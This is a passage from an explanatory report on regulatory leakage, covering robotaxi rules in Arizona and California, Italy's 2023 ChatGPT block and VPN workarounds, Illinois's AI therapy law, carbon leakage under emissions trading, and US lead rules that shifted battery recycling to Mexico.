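Arizona was slow to change its rules. In November 2019, the NTSB noted that other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had. In 2021, the state legislature wrote much of the governor's 2018 order on self-driving cars into law, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The department now also has an application for testing with a safety driver, in which a company affirms that its cars can obey traffic law and that only trained people will operate them. This is closer to California's approach, but an affirmation is weaker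 than the expert review that investigators wanted.

### Did strict rules keep the industry away?

Uber's departure did not lead to a wave of companies leaving California. By January 2019, the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, roughly three times the number of companies that held one when Uber left. Permit counts don't measure how much companies drove, and Arizona's 2015 order required no reports, so there is no good way to compare the two states' test mileage from those years.

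Robotaxis, which carry the public without a driver, are a better test because they are a business rather than an experiment. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest US service. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relayed Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's fleet in September 2026. The last column divides the approximate number of cars by the area.

| Area | Waymo cars | Service area (square miles) | Cars per square mile |
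|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | More than 1,200 | More than 330 | About 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 | About 7.5 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 | About 1.4 |
| Austin | More than 300 | 150 | About 2 |

California had more than half of Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars. The cars were also more densely concentrated there, which suggests strong demand, though it may partly reflect limits on where the state let Waymo operate. But California has about five times as many people as Arizona, and Arizona had slightly more Waymo cars per resident. The comparison therefore shows that strict rules did not keep Waymo out of California, but it doesn't show that strict rules attract companies.

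Waymo's California service is still growing. It provided 1.53 million rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data analyzed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, nearly half of them without a passenger.

California's strict rules did slow the rollout of driverless cars there. Arizona had allowed cars with nobody inside since 2015, while California's rules for testing them took effect in April 2018. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, but California did not let it charge for them in San Francisco until August 2023. Regulation does not explain all of that gap, since San Francisco is harder to drive in. Waymo also needs California's approval to enter new territory. In August 2026 the state allowed it to expand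 in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo was carrying passengers in San Diego by September 1.

Tesla better supports the view that strict rules drive companies away. In June 2025, when Texas did not require a state permit, it launched its robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat. In California, where it lacked the permits for driverless service, it offered rides that summer with an employee behind the wheel. Tesla kept the version without a driver out of the state that restricted it, which looks like geographic exclusion. But Tesla has its headquarters and a large factory in Austin, so it had good reasons to start there whatever the rules were.

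### Why test cars left and robotaxis stayed

Uber could leave California easily because it had only 16 cars there and Arizona wanted them. Its software worked only on routes that Uber had already mapped, which could have slowed a move to an unfamiliar city, but the company had been testing in Arizona for months. Uber also did not depend on San Francisco's customers, since test cars need traffic, intersections and pedestrians, and Phoenix's suburbs have enough of all three.

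The two cars that came back in March 2017 were for development work, according to Fortune's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Streets of San Francisco* (2017). Uber had engineers and its headquarters in the city, so convenience for its staff may have been enough to justify a permit even without passengers.

A robotaxi company has to operate where its customers are, which gives it a reason to comply with local rules. A factory that moves abroad can often still ship goods to its old customers, but a car in Phoenix can't pick up someone in San Francisco. Leaving California would mean giving up about 1.5 million rides a month.

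A company can move its cars to another state even if its riders can't follow. If California had refused Waymo's expansion in August, the company might have sent the cars meant for San Diego to Nashville or Orlando, where it was also growing. The leakage rate could then be high when measured in cars, even though San Diego's residents would have gone without the service. This kind of leakage is most likely while cars are scarce. Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If Waymo had enough cars for every city that would allow them, a refusal in one state would give it less reason to add cars in another.

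## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, Italy became the first Western democracy to block ChatGPT, and many Italians looked for a way around the block. Someone in Rome can use a chatbot while appearing to be in Paris, whereas a robotaxi passenger has to be where the car is. The block began suddenly, covered one country and ended after four weeks, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbors. Nobody has managed a similar comparison for borrowed face searches.

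### The order and the return of service

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. Ten days earlier, a breach had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The authority also objected to how OpenAI collected personal data to train its models. It also said that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI intended it for users over 13, as Garante Privacy (2024) restated in a later decision.

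The order bound OpenAI, which responded by blocking users who connected from Italy. It did not bind the public, so an Italian who found another way to reach ChatGPT was not breaking it.

OpenAI's managers met the regulators by video on April 5. Six days later, the regulators agreed to suspend their order if the company made seven changes by April 30, and set later deadlines for two more. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists all nine. The table combines two similar changes and shows who each change had to reach.

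| What OpenAI had to do | Whom it had to reach, at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data | Anyone whose data it had used |
| Let people object to the use of their data | People connecting from Italy |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or erase it | People connecting from Italy |
| Show users the privacy notice when they register or return | Users connecting from Italy |
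| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Users, with no country given |
| Ask users their age and turn away minors | Users connecting from Italy |
| Propose real age verification by May 31 | Children under 13, and older minors without a parent's consent |
| Run an information campaign by May 15 | The Italian public |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28 (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023). It had new warnings and let users keep their chats out of training, according to DW's *Italy lifts ban on ChatGPT after data privacy improvements* (2023).

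### How a user appears to be abroad

Every internet connection has a numerical address, and a website can look up which country an address belongs to. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server elsewhere, which passes it on to the website. The website receives only the server's address, so a person in Milan who picks a French server appears to be in France. Tor, free software for anonymous browsing, has a similar effect by sending traffic through a chain of volunteer-run computers called relays.

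A VPN takes a few minutes to set up and may be free. But many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so some people could probably get around the block at home but not at work.

### The first study of Italian programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published estimates of the block's effects three weeks after it began, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public action. Their sample had 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. They subtracted the change in Austrian and French output after the block from the change in Italian output, a method called difference-in-differences.

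Their headline result is that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. The 50% refers only to releases, which are finished versions of software published for others to install, by users who listed a company or other organization on their profile. On an average day, about 2.4% of those users published a release. On April 3 and 4, the Italian figure was 1.2 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison. Over the next three working days, there was no significant difference.

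This is weak evidence that output halved. Only about 960 of the Italians listed an organization, so the estimate amounts to roughly 12 fewer people publishing a release on each of the two days. The standard error is consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users without an organization. Only one of the 16 estimates of the block's effect in the main results is statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 independent tests, although this one was for releases, the measure the two economists preferred.

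The method can isolate the block's effect on output if Italian programmers would otherwise have kept pace with Austrian and French ones, but it can't identify the cause of that effect because GitHub doesn't record who uses ChatGPT. Output might have fallen because people lost a useful tool or because they spent time setting up a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the VPN explanation likely and read the quick recovery as a sign that people had regained access. However, output would also have recovered, without any leakage, if programmers had simply learned to manage without ChatGPT.

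### The rise in circumvention

The same study looked for circumvention more directly, using daily data on Google searches about VPNs and on Tor users across 25 EU countries. The economists used the other countries' figures to estimate what Italy's would have been without the block.

Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on April 3 and averaged 21 points above it over the working week. These are points on Google's scale, which sets the busiest day to 100, not percentages of all searches. The gap shrank over the next three days, but this doesn't suggest that people stopped using VPNs, since someone who has installed one doesn't need to search for it again.

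The number of people using ordinary Tor relays barely changed, but use of Tor "bridges", which are relays not on the public list, rose by about 9%. The study suggests that Italians chose bridges so that ChatGPT would not recognize and reject their connections. This explanation is doubtful because a bridge is where traffic enters Tor, and a website sees only where traffic leaves. A bridge would be more useful to someone whose office network blocks Tor.

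Other evidence also shows that people tried to get around the block but gives little idea of how many. AtlasVPN, a company that sells VPNs, estimated that VPN traffic from Italy had risen by 400%, according to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*. That percentage means little without a starting level. If 1% of Italians had used a VPN before, a 400% increase would bring the share to 5%.

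Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, studied Italian posts about ChatGPT on the social network X. In a random sample of 750, they found 17 that explained how to use a VPN, 14 whose writers said they were using one and 11 that advertised other chatbots. They concluded that such bans are likely to be ineffective. Fourteen posts are too few to support that conclusion, especially since they had used "VPN" as one of the keywords to select posts.

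### Later studies disagree about the damage

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the block. This time they found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, though Italians closed about a third fewer "issues", the entries that track bugs and requests. The results on searches and Tor did not change.

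Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day. The economists suggested that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with wrong answers they could not spot. After a correction for testing many outcomes, this increase is no longer significant at the 5% level, but a rise in the share of these users' proposed code changes that project owners accepted remains significant.

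A longer study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including all four weeks of the block. Italian output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

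The different time spans don't fully explain the conflict, because Bonabi and colleagues also found an 8.7% drop in the first week alone. The studies also used different comparison countries and defined new and experienced users differently. The 2024 paper mostly measured whether a user was active on a given day, while the 2025 paper measured how much they did, though the 2024 results were similar when the economists used counts. The direction of the effect on beginners is therefore unsettled. The longer study is probably the better guide to the block as a whole, since the other covers only the block's first few working days.

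Bonabi and colleagues argued that VPNs had not distorted their result, because the estimate for the first week was similar and few people would have had time to adopt a VPN by then. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. If the people counted as losing access include some who kept it, the true effect of losing ChatGPT is larger than 6.4%. The estimated weekly falls were about 8%, 3%, 1% and 7%. The first three would fit a steady return to ChatGPT through VPNs, but the fourth doesn't, and most of the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

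The papers also contradict each other on whether Italians could switch to other chatbots. According to the 2024 paper, the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues are more convincing because they give specific European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, both after the block. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. If many programmers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported, but the fall was similar in supported and unsupported languages.

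Financial analysts provide separate evidence that the block reduced use. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. A 2025 journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, reports that forecasts also became less accurate. Neither should have happened if every analyst had used a VPN, which banks are likely to forbid.

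### What leaked and what did not

The searches show that some individuals kept using ChatGPT through VPNs, but nobody has measured how many. The leakage rate would be the number who did so divided by the number who stopped connecting from Italian addresses. The fall in analysts' forecasts suggests that this rate was below 100%. OpenAI could probably estimate it more precisely by checking how many accounts opened in Italy began logging in from other countries.

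The block may have worsened privacy for people who got around it. They were still giving OpenAI their data, without the protections the Garante was negotiating, and now a VPN company handled their traffic too. Some people on X raised this concern at the time, and searches for free VPNs rose along with searches for ChatGPT.

The changes OpenAI made to get the order lifted were much harder to avoid than the block, because they applied to the service itself. Once ChatGPT was back, most Italians had no reason to use a VPN to appear to be in another country, and doing so would have risked losing their new rights. The age check was an exception, since a 12-year-old could avoid it with a VPN, but lying was easier because the check relied on the age a user typed in.

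Some of the changes went beyond Italy. The authority had asked for several of the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, which left OpenAI free to offer them more widely. When the service returned, the regulator described it as having "enhanced transparency and rights for European users", according to The Vibes' *Italy lifts ban on ChatGPT after OpenAI addresses privacy concerns* (2023). Anyone could read the new information page, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that it also explained to people who had never used ChatGPT how OpenAI might have trained on their data. These changes could spread fairly easily because the GDPR already applied across the EU, so OpenAI could expect other regulators there to make similar demands.

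### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois restricted a type of chatbot rather than a single product. A law that took effect in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Baker Donelson, *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*). Without a professional involved, AI may do only administrative and support work and may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients (Orrick, *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery*, 2025). Peer support and religious counseling are exempt (*An Illinois AI therapy ban*, 2025).

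At least one app, Ash, withdrew from Illinois. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that Ash, which advertised itself as the "first AI designed for therapy", stopped people there from creating profiles and showed them a notice that the state was still working out its policy. Wellness apps such as the meditation guide Calm could stay. Ash blocked users in one place and kept operating elsewhere, as OpenAI did in Italy and some firms have done under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

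People in Illinois who wanted to talk to an AI about their problems hardly needed a VPN, because ChatGPT was still available. OpenAI does not market it as therapy, but many people use it that way, and AEI, a think tank, pointed out that the law gives little guidance on such cases. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* predicted that people would keep using chatbots this way. That is very plausible, but it counts as leakage only when people turn to a general chatbot because they can no longer get an app like Ash.

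Whether a switch from Ash to ChatGPT counts as leakage depends on what Illinois meant to restrict. If the state was targeting companies that sell AI as therapy, the switch is substitution, and the law worked as intended. If it wanted to stop people from relying on a machine for treatment, the switch is leakage, and could be harmful if a general chatbot handles a crisis worse than an app built for therapy. Researchers could apply the methods used in Italy here too, by comparing how often people in Illinois and in neighboring states sought emotional support from general chatbots before and after August 2025.

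## Carbon prices and lead limits: how much pollution moved

Nobody counted the Italians who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, but pollution is better recorded. Large plants in many countries must report their emissions, governments measure the air around some of them, and customs officers record what crosses a border. Economists have used these records for decades to estimate how much pollution moves when one place tightens its rules. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than 100%.

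### Why economists expect pollution to move

Suppose a country charges its factories €50 for every ton of carbon dioxide, and a steelmaker there emits two tons for each ton of steel. Unless the steelmaker finds a cleaner method, its steel now costs €100 more per ton to make. A foreign rival with the same costs but no carbon charge can win its customers if shipping adds less than €100 per ton, and the emissions then happen abroad. The steelmaker may also build its next plant abroad. Economists use the term "pollution haven effect" when polluting production shifts toward places with weaker rules because other places tightened theirs.

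Emissions can rise abroad even if no firm loses a sale. When a country burns less coal and gas, the world price of those fuels falls, and people elsewhere burn more. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a research review (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), calls this the energy channel and the loss of sales and investment the competitiveness channel. It also describes leakage within a country, which happens when a rule exempts small firms and production shifts to them. Cleaner technology can also spread abroad, which makes leakage smaller or even negative.

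The steelmaker would keep its customers if shipping cost €120 a ton. *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments* (Wang, 2025) lists transport costs among the reasons heavy industry seldom moves, along with the money already sunk into a plant and the benefits of being near related businesses. Some firms have to be where their customers are, as Waymo does in San Francisco. The charge may also be too small to matter. At €5 a ton, it would raise the steelmaker's costs by only €10, which is probably less than the cost of shipping steel from another continent. Price also matters less for some products. Much of what the chemical industry exports is medicine and similar goods, and Chen and colleagues point out that innovation strongly affects those sales.

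### How emissions trading works

Most of the evidence on carbon comes from emissions trading. A government caps the total emissions of the plants in the scheme, lowers the cap over time, and issues permits, each good for one ton. Companies get some permits free, buy the rest, and can trade them. At the end of the year, each company must hand in enough permits to cover its emissions or pay a heavy fine. A company that can cut emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't, and the price they agree on becomes the price of carbon. The EU's scheme, launched in 2005, covers about 40% of the bloc's greenhouse gas emissions. By 2025, 38 such schemes covered about 23% of global emissions.

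### What models predict

Chen and colleagues found 79 studies of leakage from these schemes. Economists used models to predict leakage in 41 of them and measured what had happened in the other 38. The reviewers dropped 15 of the measurement studies because of a medium or high risk of bias, which left 64 studies in total.

Only 25 of the modeling studies gave leakage rates that the reviewers could compare. The predictions ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. At the average rate, a scheme that cuts 100 tons at home cuts 73 tons overall. But the average is a poor forecast for any particular scheme. One model predicted that EU climate policy would have 28% leakage through the competitiveness channel, but only 3% if China joined. Another predicted 45% for California's scheme.

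The reviewers compared 217 predictions to see which features went with lower leakage. The table converts their results into percentage points.

| Difference between predictions | Predicted leakage rate |
|---|---|
| The scheme covers another 10% of world emissions | About 5 points lower |
| The policy includes a border charge or a subsidy tied to output | About 9 points lower |
| The carbon price is $10 higher | About 2 points lower |
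| The model covers the whole economy, not one sector or market | About 17 points lower |

Wider coverage lowers leakage because it leaves fewer places for production to go. A city or state acting alone covers a tiny share of any activity, so it is likely to see more leakage.

The carbon price result looks backward, since a higher price gives firms more reason to leave, and it is probably not a real effect. In most of the models, the economist sets an emissions target and the model calculates the price, so the price depends on many of the same things as leakage, such as how many countries take part. When the reviewers kept only the models that mostly take the price as given, the effect was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

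The last row is a reason to distrust any single prediction. Switching to a whole-economy model lowers the predicted leakage rate by almost twice as much as adding a border charge or subsidy does, yet earlier reviews found higher leakage in whole-economy models.

### What happened under real carbon prices

Studies of actual outcomes seldom estimate a leakage rate. They test for narrower effects, such as whether firms that pay a carbon price opened more subsidiaries abroad than similar firms that don't. Chen and colleagues pooled the results in four groups.

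| What might move | Evidence | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods | 13 estimates from 3 studies | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| Electricity trade between US states | 60 estimates from 4 studies | 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46) |
| Emissions within a firm | 4 studies | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) |

An effect of zero means the carbon price moved nothing. Only the investment interval excludes zero, so investment is the only group with clear evidence of leakage. The reviewers conclude that investment is the main form of leakage. Their numbers don't quite support that, because the four rows measure different things, from the carbon in imports to the number of subsidiaries, so 1.07 isn't comparable with 0.03.

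The electricity row does not show how the response differed by fuel. Coal plants outside the regulated states generated slightly more power, a statistically significant increase. Other plants, mostly gas, seem to have increased their output much more, though the estimate is imprecise. Fell and Maniloff studied the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a scheme for power plants in northeastern states. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, report that Fell and Maniloff found coal plants inside the region ran less and efficient gas plants nearby ran more, which implied leakage of about 50%. Total emissions still fell. Gas power emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal power, so even if gas plants outside the region had replaced all the lost coal power, only about half of the emissions would have moved.

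In China, companies in regional trial schemes shifted emissions to sister companies outside them, but researchers found no such shift by multinationals in the EU scheme. Companies in the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well, an effect called negative leakage.

The Chinese trials also drove investment to other regions and countries within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a ton. Cost alone can't easily explain such a quick shift. Moving to the next province may be much easier than moving abroad. Chen and colleagues suspect that regional schemes leak more than national ones, although the modeling studies show no clear difference. If they are right, the concern applies to most American limits on facial recognition, which are also local.

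### Where companies build new plants

A statistically significant effect on investment can still involve very little money. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, estimated how the carbon price affects the chance that a company adds capacity in a given country. Their 2022 working paper covers about 4,100 companies in the EU scheme and the new plants they built from 2005 to 2012. The economists estimated each company's emissions in every country where it might build, and used them to calculate what the EU's carbon price would cost it there.

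Companies avoided the carbon price, and heavier polluters avoided it more. The economists used their model to estimate what would have happened if permits had cost €30 over those years instead of an average of €13.52. Among companies investing abroad, the chance of choosing an EU country would have fallen by 0.1 percentage points. The EU would have lost €443 million of investment, or about 1% of the total in their data.

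They also tested the effect of ending free permits, which a company receives only if it builds inside the scheme. This would have reduced investment in the EU by €73 million, or 0.17%. The EU was giving out around 2 billion free permits a year, worth about €27 billion at the average price. Not all of them were meant to stop companies from leaving, and they may also have helped existing plants stay open, which the model does not cover. Even so, free permits were a very expensive way to keep €73 million of new investment.

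The effect of the carbon price disappeared when the economists gave every company in an industry the same energy needs, because industry averages hid the heavy polluters, which had the most reason to leave. The EU also decides which companies get extra free permits largely by industry. A study of German multinationals by Koch and Basse Mama suggests that this method misses the companies most likely to move. The few companies that invested more outside Europe were in businesses with less expensive equipment, which are easier to move, rather than in the industries the EU considered at risk.

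### Why predictions and measurements differ

Free permits and low prices explain part of the gap between the models and the measurements. Steel and cement makers got free permits for about four-fifths of their emissions. At a carbon price of €13.52 a ton, the steelmaker in the earlier example would owe about €27 for each ton of steel, but with the free permits it would pay only about €5. Few customers would change suppliers over €5 a ton. A model that assumes firms pay for every ton they emit will predict more leakage than anyone could have measured in those years.

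E3G, a climate think tank, says in its briefing *Maximising the investment power of the EU ETS* that free permits still cover 90% of the EU's industrial emissions. The small effects measured so far are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if companies had to pay the full price.

The measurements also leave out some leakage. Economists usually compare firms that pay a carbon price with firms that don't. If the policy makes fuel cheaper worldwide, both groups can burn more of it, and the comparison won't detect the increase. Many of the models leave out a different kind of leakage, through investment, because they assume that capital can't move between countries.

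More recent studies have found somewhat more leakage from the EU scheme. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage*, a short article in Economics Letters, reports that polluting multinationals shifted investment to countries with laxer rules during the scheme's stricter third phase, from 2013 to 2020. Wang and Kuusi's *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* uses newer data on the carbon in traded goods and finds slight leakage through trade, unlike the other trade studies in the review.

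Wang (2025) examined whether European industries bought more carbon-intensive inputs from eight emerging economies, including China and India, after unexpected policy news pushed up the carbon price. These imports rose as a share of all inputs by about 0.2 percentage points over two years, then returned to their earlier level. This could mean that companies bought abroad while they worked out how to pollute less at home. But the response was about the same in clean industries as in dirty ones. Wang suggests that the effect spread through supply chains, though something other than the carbon price may have been driving imports.

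### Companies that shifted emissions out of California

California launched a carbon trading scheme in 2013 for power plants and factories that emit at least 25,000 tons a year. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) followed 2,806 industrial plants across the United States, belonging to 511 listed companies, from 2010 to 2015, and separated companies that had trouble raising money from those that could raise it easily.

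The companies short of money cut emissions at their California plants by 33% relative to plants in other states, but raised emissions at their plants elsewhere by 29% relative to those of companies with no plants in California. Companies with easy access to money made neither change.

Bartram and colleagues think the scheme cost too little to affect rich companies, which can afford to run every plant that makes a profit. A company that can't borrow easily has to choose among its plants, and a modest new cost can change the choice. For these companies, the cost was equivalent to a 9% increase in taxes. They mostly moved production to similar plants with spare capacity, so they didn't have to build anything. Uber's move to Arizona was similarly easy because it was already running tests there.

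Total emissions at the companies short of money rose by as much as 21%, which means a leakage rate above 100%. If a company emitted 100 tons in California and 700 tons elsewhere, a 33% cut in California would remove 33 tons and a 29% rise elsewhere would add 203. The company's total would rise by 170 tons, or 21%, but its leakage rate would be over 600%. The percentages are averages across plants of very different sizes, so they may not convert directly to tons. Even so, moving production out of California can't easily explain so large an increase, and some of it may have had another cause.

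### Electricity that only changed its label

California imports about a third of its electricity and can't regulate power plants in other states, so it requires importers to hand in permits for the emissions from generating that power. This is an early example of a border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches what domestic producers pay under a rule.

Importers can avoid much of the charge without changing how anyone generates power. Suppose a California utility buys power from a coal plant in Utah that emits 100 tons an hour, while a town in Oregon buys the same amount of power from a dam. If the two buyers swap contracts, California's recorded emissions fall by 100 tons an hour and the Oregon town's rise by the same amount, but both plants run as before. Economists call this resource shuffling. The leakage rate is 100%, even though no pollution has moved.

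Cullenward (2014) writes in *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* that California's rules at first flatly prohibited resource shuffling, but the regulator then exempted a broad range of activities. Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant (2021) write in *Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers* that the ban had proved impossible to implement. An importer that does not name its source pays for emissions at a default rate of 0.428 tons per megawatt-hour, while one that can show its power came from a cleaner plant pays less. Importers therefore have a reason to name their dams and wind farms and leave their coal plants unnamed.

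Fowlie and colleagues simulated the western power grid in 2019 under several rules, with a carbon price of $17 a ton, and compared the results with actual emissions.

| Rule | Emissions across the western grid (thousand tons an hour) |
|---|---|
| Every western power plant pays | 19.5 |
| Only California's plants pay, with no charge on imports | 27.9 |
| Importers pay the default rate or prove a lower one, as in California | 27.9 |
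| All importers pay the default rate | 27.2 |
| Actual emissions in 2019 | 25.5 |

In the simulation, California's charge on imports had no effect because there was enough clean power outside the state to relabel as imports to California. Actual emissions were about 8% lower than the model predicted. The economists suggest that detailed rules and practical limits on the grid may have restrained this relabeling. That is plausible, but their model also left out some power plant operating costs, so the gap may have other causes.

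Lo Prete and colleagues compared a similar model with measurements of how much power plants ran. The model predicted leakage of 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016. The measurements were consistent with leakage of 41% to 218% in 2013 and 17% to 177% in 2016. Those ranges are too wide to show how much leaked, but both exclude zero.

The California Air Resources Board disagrees. Its *Resource Shuffling FAQ* says the program has not caused any resource shuffling and points out that two-thirds of the coal capacity once under contract to California has closed. This partly supports the board's claim, since a closed plant can't sell its power to someone else. But cheap gas also drove coal plants out of business, and the closures don't show whether importers relabeled power from dams.

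The dispute matters because officials credit cleaner imports with more than half of California's cut in greenhouse gases between 2006 and 2018.

### Used batteries and the 2009 lead standard

Lead provides much clearer evidence that a rule can move pollution to another country. Recycling a car battery involves melting the lead inside it, which can release lead into the air. In January 2009, the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter to 0.15, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021) traced what happened on both sides of the border.

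The study compared readings from air monitors within two miles of American plants that emitted lead. Some monitors were in places that already met the new limit, and others, mostly near battery recyclers, were in places that did not. Lead levels in the second group averaged 0.549 micrograms before the change. They then fell by 0.242 micrograms more than in the first group, which was 44% of their earlier average.

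Trade figures suggest that leakage, not just cleaner equipment, contributed to that drop. American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, began rising within months of the new standard, and had quadrupled by the end of 2014. By then, only 10 of the 15 battery recycling plants operating in the United States in 2007 were still open, and the country's output of recycled lead had fallen by 13%.

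Battery recycling in Mexico grew rapidly over the same years. The table compares growth in value added, the value of a plant's output minus the cost of its materials and other inputs.

| Mexican plants | 2003–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery recycling | 62% | 243% |
| Other metal industries (average) | 78% | −2% |

Battery recyclers had grown more slowly than other metal industries before the American rule changed, so a general boom can't explain what came later. A second American rule on lead smelters, announced in 2012, may have added to the shift in later years, but exports had started rising well before then.

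No one can calculate a leakage rate from these figures. Mexico did not systematically measure airborne lead outside its capital, so the size of the rise in pollution there can't be compared with the fall in the United States.

Battery recycling is unusually easy to move because controlling its lead pollution is expensive, while old batteries and recycled lead are both fairly cheap to ship. Most polluting industries have only one of these features. Tanaka and colleagues therefore present their case as a counterexample to the common view, which they quote from a 2020 World Bank report, that polluters have not moved to countries with weaker rules. The case does not show that polluters usually move. Trade law also limited where the batteries could go, because the United States has not ratified the main treaty on hazardous waste and had export agreements for such waste only with Canada and Mexico.

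### The harm near the Mexican plants

Tanaka and colleagues also looked at newborn babies, because lead can slow growth in the womb. They compared mothers living within two miles of a Mexican battery recycling plant with mothers living two to four miles away. Among babies born near the plants, 9.5% had a low birth weight (under 2.5 kilograms) before 2009. After the American rule changed, that share rose by 2 percentage points relative to babies born farther away.

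Poor families bore nearly all of this harm. In hospitals run by Mexico's health ministry, which mainly serve people without social security coverage, the share of babies with low birth weight rose by 4.8 percentage points from 12.8%. The economists found no significant effect among mothers who used private hospitals or other public ones. They compared mothers who gave birth in the same ministry hospital in the same year, so a decline in a hospital's care can't explain the result.

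Each unit of pollution that moved may therefore have done more harm in Mexico than in the United States. Mexico allowed ten times as much lead in the air, and many people near its plants had little access to good health care. An earlier study of new industrial plants in the United States found that the rate of low birth weight rose by only 0.2 percentage points among mothers living within a mile. But that study covered many kinds of plants, and battery recyclers emit far more lead than most, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the countries.

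It is unclear how much the rule improved health in the United States. Previous research suggests that the benefit to American newborns was small, but nobody had studied babies near the battery plants specifically, and many of the people who live there are also poor. The births near Mexican plants make it possible that the rule increased total harm, but we would need better evidence on the American health benefits and on how much of the pollution moved to know whether it did.

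The leakage was also avoidable. By one estimate, bringing 14 American plants down to the new limit would have cost $9.6 million a year in total, or less than $700,000 each. Mexico introduced its own emission rules for these plants in January 2015.

### Charging for carbon at the border

Border adjustments are the usual remedy for leakage through trade. An importer pays a fee based on the emissions from making a product, typically in line with what domestic producers pay, according to *Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026), a guide from the American climate policy group C2ES. In the steel example, the importer would pay the same €100 a ton as the domestic steelmaker. The foreign rival would lose its advantage in that market, and the steelmaker would have less reason to move.

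Berkeley's ban on outside facial recognition matches is a rough equivalent, because it treats a search run by someone else much like one the city runs itself. But unlike imported steel, which has to pass through customs, the name from an outside match can be given to the city by phone.

The EU created its border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), to replace free permits. The charge has been fully in force since January 2026, according to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026). The EU planned to phase it in over ten years while phasing out the free permits, so that foreign producers would not pay for emissions that European rivals can still release for free.

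Silva (2026) reported in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* that importers can start buying certificates on February 1, 2027, for goods imported during 2026. It is therefore too early to measure whether the charge reduces leakage. In the models, a border charge lowers the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, which would reduce the average prediction from 27% to about 19%.

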